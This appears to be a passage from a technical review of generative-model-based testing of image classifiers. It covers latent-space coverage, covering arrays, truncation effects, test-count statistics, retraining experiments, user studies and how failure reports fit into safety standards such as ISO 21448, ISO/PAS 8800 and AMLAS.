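Dola's team tested whether the measure responds to variety by extending sets of dSprites images. They added either images with a new value of some feature or about nine times as many images without new values. The images with new values raised three-way coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Orientation was the exception ($p=0.99$). A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so many of the new orientations produced no new pictures.

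The evidence that test sets with higher coverage expose more failures is weaker. The researchers report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But each test set contained all the images from the previous one, so neither number could fall. Almost any series of growing test sets would produce a similar correlation. A better comparison would use separate test sets of the same size. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, evaluates its test sets by the failures they expose instead, because earlier research found that higher neuron coverage doesn't always mean better defect detection.

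Coverage percentages also depend on the VAE. On each of three image collections, the VAE with the most useful dimensions gave the highest coverage for randomly chosen test images. A tester therefore can't compare 60% coverage under one VAE with 60% under another.

### Building tests from a covering array

IDC measures the coverage of an existing test set. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIT4DNN, which generates a test set with full coverage. It uses a covering array, a table with one row per test, one column per latent dimension, and an interval in each cell. In a $t$-way array, every combination of intervals for any $t$ dimensions appears in at least one row. For each row, the program draws a code from the intervals and the decoder turns it into an image. According to *TestifAI* (2026), this kind of testing assumes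 that most failures depend on only a few factors at once.

The paper illustrates the idea with images of the digit zero that vary in stroke thickness and slant, each divided into ten intervals. Ten tests can cover every interval of both features, for example by pairing the first thickness interval with the first slant interval, the second with the second, and so on. Covering every pair of intervals takes $10\times10=100$ tests.

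The array reduces the number of tests only when there are more than two dimensions, because with two, each pair of intervals is a single cell. The VAE for MNIST has nine dimensions with 20 intervals each, which makes about $5\times10^{11}$ cells. There are at most $84\times 8{,}000=672{,}000$ three-way combinations, and each test covers 84 of them. CIT4DNN covered all the possible ones with 14,658 tests.

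The radial constraint also lets a tester request rare images. In one example, a two-dimensional latent space has four intervals per dimension, and the target is a thin shell between distances 2.898 and 3.255 from the centre. The four central squares are entirely closer to the centre than the shell, so the array leaves them out. If a code drawn for one of the other squares misses the shell, a constraint solver moves it onto the shell, for example to $(-0.2,\,3)$, which is about 3.01 from the centre.

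The generated images have no labels, so CIT4DNN counts a fault when two networks trained for the same task give different answers. The table shows the share of tests with such disagreements for ordinary codes, from the shell that contains 99% of the distribution, and for rare codes, from a region that contains about one code in 10,000. The last column gives an upper limit on how often the two networks can disagree on real test images. This limit is the sum of their error rates on those images, because two classifiers can disagree only if at least one is wrong.

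| Data | Ordinary codes | Rare codes | Maximum on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 24.4% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18.6% | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 12.9% | 17.0% | – |
| Udacity (simulated driving) | 6.0% | 6.0% | – |

Disagreement rose in the rare region for four of the five collections. But even for ordinary codes, the classifiers disagreed more often than they possibly could on the real test images. Some generated images are probably ambiguous, such as a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, and disagreement on them isn't a failure. Two networks can also make the same mistake, and measuring disagreement misses that failure. These percentages therefore can't be used as failure rates for real inputs.

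The paper also compares CIT4DNN with SINVAD, an earlier test generator that searches the latent space of a VAE. According to the introduction, CIT4DNN achieved 9 times the coverage, found 6.5 times as many faults and ran 90 times as fast. In the results section, it achieved 5 times the coverage for ordinary codes and ran more than 140 times as fast. SINVAD used its full limit of five hours for every collection, whereas CIT4DNN took less than 15 minutes. On MNIST, SINVAD found 842 faults and CIT4DNN found 671, but CIT4DNN found 1,339 when it generated two tests per row.

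The gain in speed is large by either account. The gain in coverage is less informative, because CIT4DNN's arrays are constructed to guarantee full coverage and SINVAD isn't designed to achieve it. In a later comparison with equal numbers of tests, Duan and colleagues report that their own generator found more faults, and more varied ones, than either method.

### Intervals without names

A covering array contains no information about what each dimension changes, so an array for nine dimensions works for digits and for any other images whose VAE has nine useful dimensions. A row might specify interval 17 of dimension 4, which could mean a thick stroke in one VAE and a long sleeve in another. Computing an array takes time, so the researchers recommend reusing it, and they shuffle its columns to get new tests.

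The IDC study divides the dimensions into intervals without interpreting them, since accurate methods for identifying their features are "not available". If a system fails on every test from interval 17 of dimension 4, the tester still has to identify and name what that interval represents, with the difficulties described in the previous section.

Full coverage doesn't even guarantee that a feature varies. In the rotated code from the section on VAEs, both dimensions mix thickness and slant, and thickness equals $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. The ten-test array for the digit zero always puts $z_1$ and $z_2$ into the same interval, so the two values nearly cancel and all ten zeros have roughly average thickness, although the tests cover every interval of both dimensions. Covering all pairs would solve the problem here, but with more dimensions a feature can depend on more of them than the array combines.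 *M$^3$-Test* points out that what a covering array guarantees depends on how testers divide inputs into factors.

*DeepHyperion* starts from named features instead. People first look through existing digits and describe how they differ, and the researchers then choose a measurement for each feature. When they compared the measurements with people's ratings, the correlation was 0.90 for discontinuity (gaps in the stroke), 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for rotation, but only 0.05 for smoothness. A map axis based on that smoothness measure would have had a misleading label, which the check revealed before anyone used it.

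The program represents each digit as a set of curves and changes it by moving their control points slightly. It measures the new digit's features to find its cell, then subtracts the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong class from its confidence in the correct one. If the result is lower than for the digit already in the cell, the new digit replaces it. At the end, each cell contains the worst digit that the search found for it. If the classifier gets that digit wrong, this proves that a failure exists at those feature values but not that it is common.

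A tester can combine the two approaches by generating images from a covering array and then measuring their features. Dola's team did this to compare CIT4DNN with a later version of DeepHyperion, using maps with brightness, discontinuity and orientation as axes. Ordinary and rare codes together filled more map cells in under two minutes than the later DeepHyperion did in an hour. Each axis is a named feature, so the failure counts in a map's cells could go directly into a feature-level failure report. This only works for measurable features, and faces have few of them.

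### How many tests a failure rate needs

Suppose a tester wants to show that the system fails on no more than 1% of the inputs in a cell. If the true rate were 1%, it would pass $n$ independent random tests with a probability of $0.99^n$. To have 95% confidence after a run without failures, the tester needs

$$0.99^n\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx298.1,$$

which means 299 tests. For 6,561 cells, this adds up to 1,961,739 tests.

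Even that number is too low. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 299 tests in a cell only about 74% of the time, so roughly 1,700 of the 6,561 cells would show at least one failure. After one failure in a cell, the tester needs 473 tests there in total to support the same claim. The 95% confidence level also applies to each cell separately. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, a tester using the simplest correction needs 1,173 failure-free tests per cell, or about 7.7 million in total.

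Generating the images takes little time compared with the other steps. In another experiment, Byun and Rayadurgam used a VAE that takes the desired digit as an additional input, so every image comes with a label. They obtained 1,000 apparent failures from 300,256 random tests in about six minutes. At that speed, two million tests would take around 40 minutes.

Checking the labels takes longer. The researchers inspected the 1,000 apparent failures at 1.7 seconds each and confirmed 663. The others were mislabelled or too confusing for a person. This lowered the failure rate from an apparent 0.33% to 0.22%. Inspecting all two million images at the same pace would take about 930 hours. A tester can save most of this time by inspecting only the failures, but then has to assume that the generator drew the requested digit in every test that passed.

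Testing pairs of dimensions takes far fewer images but supports a weaker claim. Each pair of sections contains one ninth of all codes, so about 2,700 random images put an average of 299 into each of the 252 pairs, and a few hundred more bring the emptiest pairs up to that number. But a pair of sections contains $3^6=729$ cells, and its failure rate can stay below 1% even if the system fails on every image in seven of them. Testing pairs could therefore miss a combination of three or more features that always causes failure.

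A tester can start with pairs of features and then take more samples from the cells where failures appear. These samples have to be drawn at random from each cell, because tests chosen by a search for failures or by a covering array don't satisfy the assumption behind the formula. To convert the rates for separate cells into a rate for the system in use, the tester also has to weight each cell by its probability in the operational distribution.

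### Truncation changes which failures appear

With a StyleGAN generator, the results also depend on truncation, which pulls every code towards the average by a factor $\psi$. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested how truncation affects the failures a search finds. They used StyleGAN2 generators for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), with one classifier for each.

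Their main method mixes the styles of two classes, as Mimicry does, until the classifier changes its answer. It rejects images that differ too much from the starting image. Two people who didn't know the truncation setting then judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class. The table shows how many of the 25 images per setting they confirmed as valid. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between confirmed images, and yield is the number of confirmed images divided by the number of starting codes.

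| Truncation | MNIST confirmed | MNIST diversity | MNIST yield | CIFAR-10 confirmed | CIFAR-10 diversity | CIFAR-10 yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\psi=1$) | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2% | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7% |
| $\psi=0.8$ | 16 | 0.215 | 3.5% | 16 | 0.400 | 6.3% |
| $\psi=0.6$ | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4% | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7% |
| $\psi=0.5$ | 17 | 0.143 | 3.8% | 16 | 0.338 | 13.5% |
| Adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 9.3% | 13 | 0.421 | 5.1% |

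Without truncation, more than half of the apparent failures on MNIST were no longer valid digits. At $\psi=0.6$, that share fell to a fifth, but the confirmed failures were more alike. The difference between 20 and 17 confirmed images could be due to chance. On Fashion MNIST, people accepted 23 of the 25 images even without truncation, so there was little room for improvement.

The adaptive method lowers $\psi$ separately for each starting code until the image is good enough to use. On MNIST, it had more than double the yield of the best fixed setting and the highest diversity. On CIFAR-10, it did barely better than no truncation.

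The yield ("fault rate" is the paper's term) measures the efficiency of the search, not how often the classifier fails. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 4.7% to 13.5% although the classifier stayed the same.

Truncation alone can change the classifier's answer. In a second method, the researchers lowered only $\psi$, in steps. On Fashion MNIST, this produced 25 changed answers from 93 starting codes, and people accepted all 25 images. Truncation pulls the whole code towards the average and can change many features at once, so these failures are hard to attribute to any one feature.

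CIT4DNN does the opposite, generating images from rare codes far from the centre. Its developers checked realism only for images from ordinary codes, so some of the additional disagreement on rare digits may come from images that no longer look like digits. Truncation would remove many such images, but it would also make rare features rarer, leaving few images in the outer cells. If a tester divides a latent dimension into ten intervals of equal probability, getting 299 tests in the highest one requires about 3,000 images without truncation. At $\psi=0.6$, only about 1.6% of images fall in that interval, so about 18,000 are needed.

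## Using feature-level failure reports to debug and retrain

When a failure report links a classifier's errors to thick strokes, an engineer can respond in four ways: stop using the classifier on thick digits, thin the strokes before classifying them, collect more thick digits for training, or generate them. Each response relies on a different part of the attribution, so a report may be reliable enough for one but not for another.

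### Four responses to the same report

Restricting use requires the least evidence. A program that measures thickness can send every digit with strokes wider than six pixels to a person. This works even if thickness is only a proxy for the real cause, such as a pen that also smears ink, as long as thick digits keep failing more often. Suppose that 4% of digits are this thick, and that the classifier misreads 12% of them and 1% of the others. The overall error rate is $0.04\times12\%+0.96\times1\%=1.44\%$. If people make no mistakes, the restriction lowers this rate by 0.48 percentage points, which is a third of all errors. People then have to read 4% of the digits, most of which the classifier would have got right.

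Thinning the strokes helps only if it removes the cause of the failures. It is also an easy way to test the report, because the engineer can run the classifier on the same scanned digit before and after thinning, without a generator. Thinning can leave gaps in uneven strokes, so the engineer should apply it only above the threshold and inspect the results.

Collected scans of thick digits also contain the features that usually occur with thick strokes, including smears, so they can help even if the report identifies the wrong one of two correlated features. Generated digits add only what the latent direction changes. If smears cause the failures and the generator produces clean thick strokes, training on its images may not fix the fault. Generating images is quicker than collecting them, but it depends on all four links of the attribution: control, isolation, cause and transfer.

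### One report from fix to retest

Suppose the engineer decides to generate thick digits. Before retraining, she sets aside 500 scanned digits with thick strokes and a larger set with ordinary strokes, all written by people whose handwriting is not in the training data. The original classifier misclassifies 60 of the 500. She then moves the codes of training digits along the thickness direction, measures the new images, discards any that people can't read, and retrains the classifier on the original data and the remaining 2,000 images. She also trains three other versions for comparison. The numbers in this example are invented.

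| Training | Errors on 500 thick scanned digits |
|---|---|
| Original classifier | 60 |
| Longer training, no new images | 57 |
| 2,000 random generated digits added | 45 |
| 2,000 generated slanted digits added | 44 |
| 2,000 generated thick digits added | 20 |

Retraining on the thick digits removed 40 errors, but retraining on random digits from the same generator removed 15, so only the difference of 25 is evidence that the report helped. The comparison with slanted digits rules out that any edit along a latent direction would have worked as well.

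Because all versions read the same 500 digits, the engineer can compare them digit by digit. Suppose 30 digits fool only the version trained on random images and 5 fool only the one trained on thick digits. If the two versions were equally good, these 35 digits would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a 30-to-5 split is very unlikely to arise by chance. She should still repeat the training with several random seeds, since one lucky run could produce the same result.

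The retest also has to include ordinary digits. If their error rate rose from 1% to 1.4%, the overall rate would rise from 1.44% to about 1.50%, even though errors on thick digits had fallen by two thirds. She should also use a separate set of images to choose between versions, because choosing the one with the fewest errors on the 500 test digits would make the repair look better than it is.

### User studies of failure explanations

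The example assumes that the engineer understood the report. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn and Yang) points out that researchers know little about how practitioners search for failures in vision models. Three user studies provide some evidence about whether explanations help. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could discover planted biases. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether groups of failing images led people to correct descriptions of a fault. *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) examined which explanations seemed plausible. Of the three, only the first used images generated from a latent space.

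| Study | Participants | What they saw | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | 240 lay participants | Images along a latent direction, highlighted concepts, or a plain grid of examples | Mark which features a classifier uses |
| Johnson and colleagues | 15 computer science students | 20 images from a failure group or a random set of errors | Describe where an object detector fails |
| Zohdinasab and colleagues | Software engineering researchers (48 questionnaires) | Measured feature values and two kinds of heatmap | Select plausible explanations for single errors |

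Sixt and colleagues drew two kinds of block animals that differed in leg position. They made colour and block shape correlate with the kind of animal, trained a classifier, and then changed one feature at a time to see what it had learned. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of its answers, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the shape 3.9%. Even changing the background, which they had not correlated with the kind of animal, flipped 2.6%, although in no consistent direction.

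The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn a code $z$ back into an image. Its output was a linear function of the code, $f = w^\top z + b$, so moving the code by $\alpha w$ changed the output by exactly $\alpha w^\top w$. Participants who saw images generated from the moved codes did about as well overall as those who saw a grid of 50 ordinary examples sorted by the classifier's output, and identified some features more accurately. Participants who saw highlighted concepts did worse than the grid group.

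That result is a reason not to assume that generated images explain more than ordinary ones. But the direction $w$ changes everything the classifier uses at once, so participants had to separate legs, colour and shape themselves. The study tested latent-space images but not feature-level reports, which separate such features by changing one channel at a time and naming the result.

Johnson and colleagues used a real detector with naturally occurring faults. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, grouped similar photographs on which the detector made many errors. Participants looked at one group at a time and wrote a description such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then searched for photographs matching the description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object.

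Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check. Of those, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The other 44 descriptions could concern rare situations, for which these percentages may not hold.

Participants could not judge whether a description was correct from how well it fitted the images. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two algorithms. The researchers suspect that the algorithms pick out the failing images from a larger group on which the detector does well. A search along a latent direction can mislead in the same way if the tester keeps only the failures. Three people described each group, and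 their descriptions were all equivalent for only a quarter of the groups. A tested feature name could reduce this disagreement, but no participant received one.

Zohdinasab and colleagues came closest to the digit example. They showed the researchers images of fives that had been misclassified, each with heatmaps from two methods and its measured brightness, orientation and gaps in the stroke. The features were hand-defined, like those in *DeepHyperion*. Respondents chose the feature values in 24% of answers and the two types of heatmap in 30% and 22%. They could choose several explanations but chose none in 37% of answers, compared with only 13% for film reviews that a text classifier had misclassified.

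In half of the cases where respondents chose a digit's feature values as an explanation, they chose neither heatmap, so the two kinds of explanation may complement each other. But nobody knew the true causes of the errors, so respondents may have chosen explanations that were plausible but wrong. They also saw measurements for only one digit at a time, rather than a failure rate for thick digits or a pair of images that differed only in thickness.

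### Rules written in simulator parameters

A simulator avoids much of the naming problem, because its developers have already labelled its controls. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, used this in a method called SEDE. They tested three networks for monitoring drivers, two that classify head pose and one that locates facial landmarks. Their simulators have 13 or 23 parameters, including head angles and lamp position. SEDE works in four steps:

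1. An earlier method, HUDD, groups real photographs on which the network fails by the similarity of their heatmaps.
2. For each group, evolutionary searches find simulated faces with similar heatmaps that also fail, and then nearby faces that the network gets right.
3. A rule learner compares the two sets and writes a rule, for example that the head turns by more than 60 degrees and the light comes from above 45 degrees.
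4. The simulator draws new faces that satisfy the rule, with correct labels, for retraining.

The first step matters because a group of failing images with several causes could produce a confusing rule. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2024) reports that clustering can separate root causes even when some account for only a small percentage of the failing images.

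SEDE produced rules for 26 of 31 groups. For one of the head-pose networks, accuracy was 87.0% on random simulated faces but between 6.2% and 79.8% on faces that satisfied a rule. Fahmy and colleagues found a significant drop in accuracy for 25 of the 26 rules, so the rules describe simulated images on which the networks perform poorly. That head-pose network classified only 51.65% of the real test photographs correctly, so its failure rates in the simulator are a poor guide to its failure rates in use.

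Some conditions in a rule don't cause failures. The rule learner omits parameters that don't separate failing from passing faces, but SEDE then adds each one's range among the failing faces. A rule might therefore require an upward head angle only because all the faces in the group, failing or not, look up. An engineer can test a condition by removing it and generating new faces. If the failure rate stays the same, the condition probably doesn't matter.

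A simulator parameter such as lamp position has a meaning known in advance, unlike a latent direction, and changing it doesn't change the head angle. But a simulator can only vary what its developers built. SEDE found no failing faces for one group, possibly because the real photographs showed jewellery, which the simulator can't render. A generator trained on photographs might produce jewellery without anyone having planned for it, though a tester would then have to find and name the channel that controls it. The simulators are also slow, taking 20 or 100 seconds per image.

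### Retraining on generated images

Researchers were retraining classifiers with StyleGAN images before feature-level reports became common. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, introduced AdvMix, which keeps a photograph's coarse styles and looks for fine styles that make the classifier fail. If $c$ stands for the coarse styles, $u$ for the fine ones, $y$ for the label and $L$ for the classifier's loss, training minimises the worst case:

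$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(c,y)}\Big[\max_{u}\ L\big(F_\theta(G(c,u)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The program starts from up to five random choices of fine styles and adjusts each by gradient ascent. It keeps the original label, assuming that colour and fine texture don't affect it. That assumption is reasonable if the label is smiling but would be wrong if it were lipstick.

Gowal and colleagues also included the most important control for a retraining claim, RandMix, which uses random fine styles from the same generator without searching for failures. Fahmy and colleagues made the same kind of comparison by retraining with random faces from their simulators. All accuracies in the table are for real photographs.

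| Task | Original | Random generated images | Targeted images | Gain over original | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (AdvMix) | 90.22% | 90.36% | 92.29% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Facial landmarks (SEDE) | 80.06% | 77.41% | 86.14% | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Head pose, simpler simulator (SEDE) | 51.65% | 44.33% | 56.15% | 4.5 | 11.8 |
| Head pose, detailed simulator (SEDE) | 51.03% | 55.57% | 69.68% | 18.7 | 14.1 |

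For smiling, nearly all of the gain came from searching for failures. AdvMix also beat RandMix by 0.9 to 3.1 points on three other facial features. In two of the SEDE tasks, retraining on random simulated faces made the network worse than before. Comparing the repaired network only with one retrained on random images would therefore overstate the improvement in those tasks. For the detailed simulator, comparing it only with the original network would overstate the improvement.

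An experiment with coloured digits shows that targeting matters most when the generator rarely produces the variation needed. In the training data, each digit had its own typical colour, while the test digits had random colours. With a generator that produced red, green and blue equally often, RandMix reached 88.55% test accuracy and AdvMix 85.07%. When the generator's own training data were 99.9% red, RandMix fell to 53.56% because it rarely drew the other colours, while AdvMix stayed at 85.00%. The researchers knew which feature was at fault and tested on images in which it varied, but they had coloured the digits themselves.

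SEDE's gains are larger than AdvMix's but less certain. Fahmy and colleagues used the same real test set to find the failures for their rules, choose the best of three retrained networks, and report accuracy. The random baseline was also the best of three networks, but it used no information about which test photographs had failed. HUDD did use this information, selecting random simulated faces close to each failure group, and SEDE still beat it by 6.2 to 10.4 points. Even so, the networks would have to be tested on new photographs to find out how much of the improvement carries over, especially for head pose, where all the test photographs were of one person.

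Neither comparison measured whether the repair fixed failures linked to a named feature in real photographs. AdvMix doesn't identify a feature, and SEDE's accuracies are for the whole test set. The head-pose photographs come with measured angles, so someone could check whether the improvement is concentrated in the ones that match a rule about the head. Retraining with Detect supports a narrower claim because accuracy rose only on generated faces.

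### A test with a planted shortcut

The studies by Sixt and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues ended with diagnosis, while SEDE's evaluation covered repair but didn't test whether engineers understood the rules. A single experiment could connect diagnosis to repair. Researchers would train an eyeglasses classifier on photographs in which nearly everyone with glasses also wears a hat. They would then confirm on balanced real photographs that the classifier relies on hats, since a correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee this. They would also train classifiers with other shortcuts and one with none.

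Engineers who don't know about the shortcut would then receive feature-level reports, heatmaps, or raw failures. The raw failures should appear in a plain grid with correctly classified photographs, sorted by the classifier's output, because a grid like this did well in the study by Sixt's team. All groups would have the same amount of time and the ability to search for photographs to test their ideas, since some of Johnson's participants said they had missed being able to search.

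The experiment would measure diagnosis and repair separately:

- **Diagnosis:** each engineer describes the cause in their own words, without a list of options. Raters who don't know the engineer's group judge the description. Confident diagnoses of the classifier without a shortcut count as false alarms.
- **Repair:** each engineer describes 500 real photographs to add to the training data. The researchers supply them and retrain every classifier in the same way, then test it on new photographs of people with glasses but no hat and with a hat but no glasses.

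Retraining on two further sets of 500 photographs, one chosen at random and one chosen by someone who knows about the hats, would provide a scale for scoring the repairs. If these sets give accuracies of 70% and 90%, an engineer whose photographs give 85% has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over random choice. This measure is more informative than asking engineers whether they would deploy the classifier. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants considered a classifier fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

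To test whether engineers check the images, some should receive reports with a wrong feature name, such as "beard" for the channel that controls hats. If they request photographs of bearded people without checking, the reports are safe to use only when the feature names are correct.

The number of engineers the experiment needs depends on how much the reports help. Suppose each engineer diagnoses one classifier and the comparison group is right 35% of the time, as Johnson's participants were with random errors. The experiment then needs about 26 engineers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 73% at the 5% significance level, and about 194 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 49%.

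## Using feature-level failure reports in a risk argument

An engineer can repair a fault without knowing how often it occurs, but needs to know this to argue that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose a hospital wants the digit classifier to read handwritten doses. A misread digit could give a patient seven milligrams instead of one, so the hospital asks the developers for a risk argument, meaning a set of claims, with evidence, that such errors will be rare enough. The argument needs four things:

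- the conditions under which the classifier makes dangerous errors, such as thick strokes;
- how often each condition occurs in the hospital;
- the probability of an error under each condition;
- grounds for believing that the list of conditions is complete enough.

A feature-level failure report contributes directly to the first item. It may include an estimate of the third, but only for generated images. It contains nothing about the pens the hospital's staff use, and a search that finds ten failure conditions may have missed others. Le Coz and colleagues present their failure conditions as a way to control risk in safety-critical applications, but they don't measure how often those conditions would occur in use.

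### Where current guidance has room for these reports

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where a vehicle causes harm even though nothing in it has broken, for example because the software misinterprets a camera image. One of its main concepts is the triggering condition. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, defines this as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. In its example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

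A confirmed report that a sign detector fails in low sun would describe a possible triggering condition. Someone still has to work out what the vehicle does after the error, since missing a stop sign is dangerous at speed but harmless if the car is parked. An influential style channel can't be treated as a triggering condition until a tester has identified the feature it controls and found that feature on real roads.

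The standard has separate evaluations for the residual risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A failure report can turn an unknown scenario into a known one, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones remain. The titles of the standard's main clauses mention neither generated tests nor latent features. The 2022 edition is still current. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute, gives 14 October 2025 as the start of the revision that will replace it, and ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft.

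*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, to AI. It leaves hazard analysis to those two standards, so engineers would use a failure report later, when they analyse why the AI component falls short. The document has clauses on analysing the safety of datasets and on safety analysis based on test results.

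*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that this analysis can lead to new data and testing requirements, and that each safety requirement should have a two-way link to its dataset requirements. For example, a requirement to misread at most 1% of thick digits might link to a requirement for 5,000 scanned thick digits in the training data. An engineer who wanted to remove those scans could then see which safety requirement depended on them.

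Generated data can already be part of such a dataset. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews real and synthetic driving data against the safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800. One entry covers collections of rare events, some real and some synthetic. According to the review, this work addresses completeness explicitly but representativeness only partly or implicitly. Generated tests have the same weakness, because a tester can request rare features without knowing how rare they are.

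ISO's draft of August 2024 included the heading "Interpretable latent features" in a list of safety measures for training, so the heading concerned how developers build a network rather than how they test one. The contents list of the published edition gives only the titles of the annexes, so it doesn't show whether the heading was kept. ISO has listed this edition as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

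Another difficulty is deciding what error rate is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper says this has not been done for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

Errors with a common cause make that translation harder. Suppose a detector misses a stop sign in 10% of video frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign in five consecutive frames is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. If low sun causes all the misses, the detector may miss the sign in every frame on 10% of approaches. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, but an engineer with a report linking the misses to low sun would know not to treat them as independent.

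*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out six stages for building a safety case, a structured risk argument with its supporting evidence. It covers vehicles and other fields, including medicine. The University of York still offers the method on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

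In the fifth stage, verification, engineers test the model on data that its developers have not seen. They must report the results in terms meaningful to a safety engineer and show how well the tests cover the named dimensions of variability. One example is a road sign classifier with 43 classes of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. According to the guidance, proving that a network is robust to pixel changes below 0.06 does little to show how it will cope with rain. A report that identifies a style channel only by its number also does little to show how the network will cope with such conditions.

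Of the three texts, AMLAS is the most explicit about generated tests. Its examples of verification evidence include DeepRoad, which uses GANs to create driving scenes on which a system behaves inconsistently. Under AMLAS, the evidence should list the scenarios, the model's results and the correct labels. Its description of the verification stage doesn't mention latent features.

AMLAS requires verification data to be hidden from developers, because they might otherwise find a model that avoids the particular failures in a test set without being robust to the whole class of failures. This limits how they can reuse a failure report. If they have retrained the digit classifier on thick strokes from one generator, more images from that generator are no longer an independent test.

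### Weighting failure rates by their frequency in use

Suppose the classifier fails on 10% of thick digits and 0.5% of the others. If 5% of the generated digits are thick, the failure rate in testing is

$$0.05\times10\%+0.95\times0.5\%=0.975\%,$$

which is just within a limit of 1%. But many of the hospital's staff write with felt-tip pens, so 20% of the digits it processes are thick. The failure rate in use is then

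$$0.20\times10\%+0.80\times0.5\%=2.4\%,$$

although the classifier is the same. In general, if every input belongs to exactly one cell, the failure rate in use is

$$R=\sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of inputs in use that belong to cell $i$ and $p_i$ is the failure rate in that cell.

The hospital can estimate the weights without labelling any digits, because a program can measure stroke thickness. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen digits are thick, the true share is probably between 17.5% and 22.5%. If the two failure rates are exact, this range puts $R$ between about 2.2% and 2.6%. The hospital has to repeat the measurement if it changes its pens or opens a new ward. For the eyeglasses classifier, people would have to rate a random sample of photographs for features such as eyebrow height.

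The calculation also assumes that generated and real digits in the same cell fail at the same rate. Leakage can make this false. Suppose the thickness direction also slants the digits, so that 80% of generated thick digits are slanted, compared with 30% of thick digits in the hospital. The classifier fails on 12% of thick slanted digits and 2% of thick upright ones. Thick digits then fail 10% of the time in testing, as before, but only 5% of the time in the hospital.

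Setting the total weight of thick digits to 20% doesn't correct this, because the tests still divide that weight wrongly between slanted and upright digits:

| Kind of digit | Failure rate | Weight implied by the tests | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick and slanted | 12% | 16% | 6% |
| Thick and upright | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Other | 0.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Overall failure rate | | 2.4% | 1.4% |

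The 2.4% estimate is too high in this case. A tester who has measured slant can correct it by using three cells instead of two.

If nobody has measured the feature, the tester can't make this correction, and the estimate may instead be too low. Suppose smeared ink matters rather than slant, and the classifier fails on 34% of smeared thick digits and 2% of clean ones. If a quarter of the generated thick digits are smeared, the failure rate on thick digits is 10%, so the test results look the same as before. But if 60% of the hospital's thick digits are smeared, the failure rate on thick digits is 21.2% and the overall rate is 4.64%, almost twice the estimate.

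### Inputs that the generator cannot produce

Weighting the test results cannot correct for a kind of input that never appears in the tests. Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, found signs of such gaps in a StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 photographs selected from CelebA for their quality and then enhanced.

To find unusual faces in the full CelebA collection, the researchers first trained a type of VAE on it and identified the seven latent dimensions that mattered most for reconstruction. For each of the $2^7=128$ combinations of high and low values in these dimensions, they picked a random photograph with extreme values. They then used an encoder to find a StyleGAN code for each photograph and compared the regenerated face with the original.

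The mean squared error was 0.251, compared with 0.026 for faces that StyleGAN had generated itself. The pose, lighting and background stayed much the same, but other details changed, and the new faces looked more conventional than the originals.

A weak encoder could have caused the errors, so the researchers also used a gradient search to find a code for each face. This search worked almost perfectly on generated faces but largely failed on the unusual photographs. They conjecture that the generator can't produce these faces because of its training data. That is plausible but not certain, because the two photograph collections also differ in cropping and processing, and a gradient search can miss a code that exists.

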